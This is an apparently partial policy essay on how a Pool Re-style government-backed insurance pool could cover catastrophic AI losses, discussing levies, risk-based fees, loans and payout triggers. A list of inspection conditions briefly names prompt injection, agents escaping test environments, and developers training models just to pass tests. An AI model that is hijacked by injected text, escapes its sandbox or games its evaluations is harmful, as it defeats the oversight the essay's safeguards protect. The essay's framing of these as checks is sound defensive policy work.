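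### A fund built from a 1 per cent levy

A government could charge OpenAI and Anthropic 1 per cent of their revenue and save the money until it had a fund as large as Pool Re's. Their combined revenue is about $135 billion a year, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). These figures are unaudited, come from unnamed sources and extrapolate recent sales to a full year.

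The levy would raise $1.35 billion a year, or £1 billion at the exchange rate assumed earlier of $1.35 to the pound. Pool Re took 33 years to build its fund of £7.44 billion. The AI fund would match it in about seven and a half years if revenue stayed the same and the fund earned nothing, paid no claims and had no running costs. A 4 per cent return would shorten this to a little under seven years.

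The time needed depends heavily on revenue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and Anthropic's annualised revenue in 2025 at about $2 billion. At those revenues, the same levy would have taken about 175 years. Revenue could also fall. Trout and colleagues note growing concern that the AI investment boom is a bubble, and a disaster could cause a crash that reduces what the levy raises.

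The example leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which would gain an unfair advantage if only their rivals paid. But a levy on their entire revenue would also tax their income from advertising and online shopping. A real scheme would need to define AI revenue so that large companies could not easily avoid the levy.

If a disaster caused $100 billion of losses two years after the fund started, the fund would hold $2.7 billion, enough to cover less than 3 per cent of them. A full fund would cover only a tenth. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI could be far worse. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States alone, and a fund the size of Pool Re's would cover about 0.1 per cent of that. If the government raised the levy to 10 per cent, it could save $100 billion in the same seven and a half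 years, which would still cover only 1 per cent.

No feasible fund would therefore make much difference in the worst cases. A fund could still help with losses of a few billion dollars, which are too large for the AI policies now on sale but small enough for it to pay. It could also pay victims while courts decided who was responsible.

Schernberg argues that building up capital works best for rare perils, such as earthquakes and terrorism. Nobody knows how often AI will cause large losses, so the fund should at least exclude routine errors, which could drain it before a catastrophe. She also warns that a large reserve attracts political pressure to cover more risks, and may lead a government to reconsider whether the scheme needs a guarantee.

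Another fault of a flat levy is that careful and careless developers pay the same percentage. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* ranks such funds as the worst form of insurance for moral hazard, and calls them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

A government could prepare for a loss that comes before the fund has built up by making developers commit from the first day to pay more after a disaster. The California Earthquake Authority, for instance, can collect up to $1 billion from policyholders and $1.6 billion from insurers if its money runs out. Developers' commitments could start large and shrink as the fund grew.

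### A fee for the government's guarantee

Copying Pool Re's fee would be easy. If the AI scheme's premium were the $1.35 billion a year from the levy, the government would take half, or $675 million. But the fund would take about 15 years to grow as large as Pool Re's. The government could speed this up by delaying its fee until the fund reached a set size, as the Treasury seems to have done in Pool Re's early years.

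Schernberg writes that upfront fees keep a scheme disciplined because they reflect the cost of the state's risk. Pool Re's fee reflects that cost only loosely. She compares it with France, where the state reinsurer, CCR, pays 1.8 per cent of its reinsurance premiums for its guarantee, whereas Pool Re pays 50 per cent plus a share of profit. The difference suggests that such percentages depend heavily on negotiation.

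A fee based on measured risk would give developers a better reason to reduce that risk, but someone would have to measure it. Private insurers did this well in one case, nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government-commissioned report had said once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

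The same industry failed to foresee the September 2001 attacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even with little data, but can do nothing about one that nobody has thought of. AI could produce both recognised and unforeseen dangers.

Governments have information that private insurers lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyber-attack. An agency that both ran the tests and collected the fee would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so an independent actuary should turn the scores into a price.

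Any measurement would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. Task length does not measure danger directly, but it gives a sense of how much AI systems can change between annual price reviews. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. A yearly cycle is less of a problem for Pool Re because a truck bomb does much the same damage as it did thirty years ago.

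Trout proposes charging a fee for each training run. He would survey experts regularly, perhaps yearly, and keep the scale of fees fixed between surveys. For fast-moving systems, the scheme could instead reassess the fee whenever a developer trained or released a much more capable model.

Even a crude fee would be better than none. Insurers may be unable to tell which of two developers is more careful, but they can see the size of each one's operations and where customers use its products. Charging more for larger operations would discourage developers from expanding too fast, even if it did not reward care. The government could therefore charge a basic share of premium and add to it when tests found dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. A developer that refused testing would pay the highest rate.

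### Discounts and conditions

Safety-linked pricing has more potential for AI than it had at Pool Re, because it could make a catastrophe less likely as well as less damaging. The owner of the Leeds office block can install a barrier but cannot reduce the number of terrorists, whereas an AI developer decides what its model can do, who can use it and when to release it.

Nuclear insurance suggests that insurers can judge the safety of a complicated technology. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers operators' liability, employs engineers to inspect reactors and adds surcharges based on what they find. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' safety index, which is usually private. Reactors are better understood than frontier AI models, though, and change much more slowly.

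A discount might still be too small to matter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurers said they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. If a pool charged 8 per cent for $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $160 million a year, and a 25 per cent discount would save $40 million. That would pay for a lot of testing, but a company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in $40 million in about five hours, so it would be unlikely to delay an important release to earn the discount.

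Refusing cover would be more powerful. Cyber insurers already require some customers to use multi-factor authentication, which means giving a second proof of identity at login. If the law made insurance compulsory, a developer that failed to meet the pool's conditions could not operate. Because its rivals would own the pool, the developer would need a right of appeal to an independent regulator.

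The conditions should be things an inspector can check, for instance that:

- outside security experts tried to steal the model and failed
- the system resists prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of it
- independent testers looked for dangerous abilities before the release, not after it
- agents cannot escape from the environments used to test them
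- the developer keeps records that would let investigators reconstruct what an agent did.

Paperwork is easier to produce than any of these. In an American programme that encourages towns to reduce flood risk, 56 per cent of participants have reached only the two lowest grades. Schernberg found that they tend to choose easy measures, such as zoning or public information, over costly flood defences. An AI developer could similarly publish a safety policy and appoint a committee without making its models any safer.

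Insurance can even encourage concealment. Trout and colleagues report that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide investigation findings that could be used to prove negligence. An AI pool could make surprise inspections and vary its tests so that developers could not train their models just to pass them. If a developer hid an incident, the pool should still pay the victims but recover the money from the developer.

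The pool could also pay for safety work directly. Schernberg gives the example of an American homeowner who spends $60,000 raising a house above flood level. A grant covers half, and the insurance discount is worth $1,000 a year, so the owner needs 30 years to recover the rest. A Californian programme typically pays 50 to 75 per cent of the cost of strengthening a house against earthquakes, and owners also get premium discounts of up to 25 per cent. More than 23,000 homes have had the work done. These examples support copying Pool Re's power to spend up to 1 per cent of its fund on prevention, which would be up to $100 million a year for an AI fund of the same size.

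### A loan that the borrower may not survive to repay

HM Treasury would expect Pool Re to use future terrorism premiums to repay a loan. Repayment could take decades, but businesses would still want terrorism insurance after a bombing. An AI disaster could destroy the businesses whose premiums were supposed to repay a similar loan to an AI insurance pool.

Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion, the AI fund pays $10 billion and the government lends the other $90 billion at 6 per cent. Interest alone would be $5.4 billion a year, four times what the 1 per cent levy raises. To repay the loan over 20 years, the developers would have to pay about $7.8 billion a year, or 5.8 per cent of their combined revenue of $135 billion. They could do that, but with difficulty. If frightened customers or new restrictions halved their revenue, the share would rise to 11.6 per cent. If revenue fell by 90 per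 cent, the share would be 58 per cent, and the government would almost certainly not get its money back.

The scheme could survive the bankruptcy of one developer, because that developer's customers might move to rivals, whose larger revenue would then support the levy. A general loss of trust in AI would be much more damaging, because all the companies due to repay the loan would lose business at the same time.

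The loan also does not solve the judgment-proof problem. If a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt a developer, its owners lose the same amount whether or not the rest of the industry later repays the government. The surviving companies and their customers pay for the loan. A promise to repay therefore gives a reckless company little extra reason to be careful, even if taxpayers eventually recover all their money.

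Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that private insurers could cover, but many smaller developers could not pay it. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, if the disaster didn't frighten their investors. Their reported revenue has since grown so much that $20 billion is about three and a half months of OpenAI's sales. But revenue is not spare cash, and much of such a company's value lies in software and in staff who could leave.

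Trout once thought the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. In the 2025 paper he concluded that other pressures, such as the race for market share, matter at least as much. Even a developer that could pay damages might take too many risks if it feared falling behind more than it feared a lawsuit. This strengthens the case for charges and conditions that take effect before a release.

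Two changes would make repayment more reliable. Banks or parent companies could guarantee what each developer had promised to pay after a loss. The law could also apply the levy to all sales of frontier AI in the country, so that a company that bought a bankrupt developer's models would still have to pay it. New companies would then help pay for a disaster they had not caused, which is unfair and could discourage competition, but a levy on named companies would be easy to avoid.

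Pool Re's rule that it repays the government's loan only from a Surplus would work well for AI, because the AI pool would also need time to rebuild its reserve. For the largest disasters, the government should admit in advance that most of the loan would really be a grant. Trout points out that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks such as human extinction.

### Deciding when the scheme pays

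Pool Re reinsures property policies, which pay for damage no matter who caused it. If a bomb wrecks the Leeds block, the owner's insurer needs to know the cost of repairs and whether HM Treasury has certified the attack. The insurer does not have to identify the bomber or prove that anyone was careless.

AI developers mainly need liability cover, which pays people the policyholder has harmed. Suppose an AI agent that controls repairs for several electricity companies cuts off power to a region for a week. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and the electricity companies ignored a warning. A factory that lost a week's production might have to sue all of them and wait years for a court to decide who should pay. A liability scheme would also have to cover deaths and injuries, which Pool Re leaves out.

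Trout proposes simplifying such cases by copying nuclear law (*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, 2024). The developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusively liable, so they could not sue anyone else. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

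Strict liability would also give a mutual more reason to raise safety standards. Under ordinary negligence law, courts often judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. If one insurer covers every leading developer, helping one exceed that practice could eventually make the others look negligent and increase the insurer's claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that such an insurer might prefer to keep standards low. Under strict liability, it would gain only by preventing harm.

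Certification would need the most change, because HM Treasury's certificate depends partly on the aims of the organisation behind an attack, and accidents have no such aims. Trout proposes the term "Critical AI Occurrence" for an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The criteria might include the financial loss, the type of technical failure, whether the event involved a weapon such as a biological agent, and whether it affected critical infrastructure.

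Even a threshold based on money depends on which losses count as one event. Suppose the government pays losses above $1 billion from each event, and a flaw in one model costs 10,000 businesses $500,000 each over eight months (invented figures). The government pays $4 billion of the $5 billion total if the law treats this as one event, but nothing if it treats each business's loss as a separate event. The law could count losses as one event if they came from the same flaw in the same version of a model within a fixed period.

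Investigators might need months to find that flaw, so Pool Re's 21-day deadline would be too short for a final decision. The government could issue a provisional certificate once losses passed the threshold and there was good evidence that a covered model was involved. The scheme would then start paying for injuries and physical damage, and determine responsibility later. American nuclear insurers are already prepared to provide immediate financial help after an accident and send staff to handle claims.

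Pool Re's tribunal is worth copying because it can already hear secret evidence. Investigators may need extensive access to a developer's model, which raises concerns about trade secrets and security. An AI version of the tribunal would need at least one member with technical expertise.

The law would also have to specify which scheme pays when they overlap. If terrorists used AI-generated code to blow up a factory in Britain, Pool Re might already cover the damage. Schernberg adds that a scheme's scope should be predictable, and that governments should not widen it after an event. Governments would find it difficult to resist widening it if a popular company or thousands of families fell just outside the definition.

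Some harm from AI would never fit any trigger for a payout. Liability insurance works badly when nobody can identify who caused a loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of American newsrooms, which have declined because of changing business models, online advertising and social media algorithms. If AI gradually weakened an institution in a similar way, there would be no single event to certify and no obvious company to sue. Taxes or regulation would suit that kind of harm better.

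### Pre-funded, post-funded and mixed schemes

American nuclear operators became liable for one another's large accidents in 1975, but they formed a mutual and an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island, when they also began to pay premiums in advance. This suggests that a duty to pay later is not enough to make competitors watch one another. It doesn't prove that the timing of payment made the difference, because the accident itself probably frightened them into acting.

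The mixed scheme in the table combines the fixes described above. Developers would have to join a mutual, pay a levy into its fund, and provide guarantees that they could pay more after a loss. The government would lend the rest. The pre-funded scheme follows Pool Re more closely, with developers as members, and the post-funded scheme charges developers only after a disaster.

| | Pre-funded | Post-funded | Mixed |
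|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual** | Members have money at stake from the start | Members have little reason to watch one another before a disaster | Members have money at stake, and independent inspectors check them |
| **Reserve after two years** | $2.7 billion from a 1 per cent levy | Nothing | $2.7 billion, plus guaranteed payments from developers |
| **Fee** | A share of premium, which follows risk loosely | None before a loss | A basic share, plus charges based on tests |
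| **Discounts** | Possible, but small beside developers' revenue | No advance premium to discount | Discounts, plus the power to refuse cover |
| **Loan if the developer responsible goes bankrupt** | Survivors repay what they can, and taxpayers bear the rest | The same, but the government has to lend more | Guarantees pay first, then survivors and taxpayers |
| **Trigger** | Must be quick enough to release the fund | Must also identify who will pay the later levy | Provisional payments first, responsibility later |
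| **Losses in the trillions** | Taxpayers and victims bear almost everything | The same | The same |
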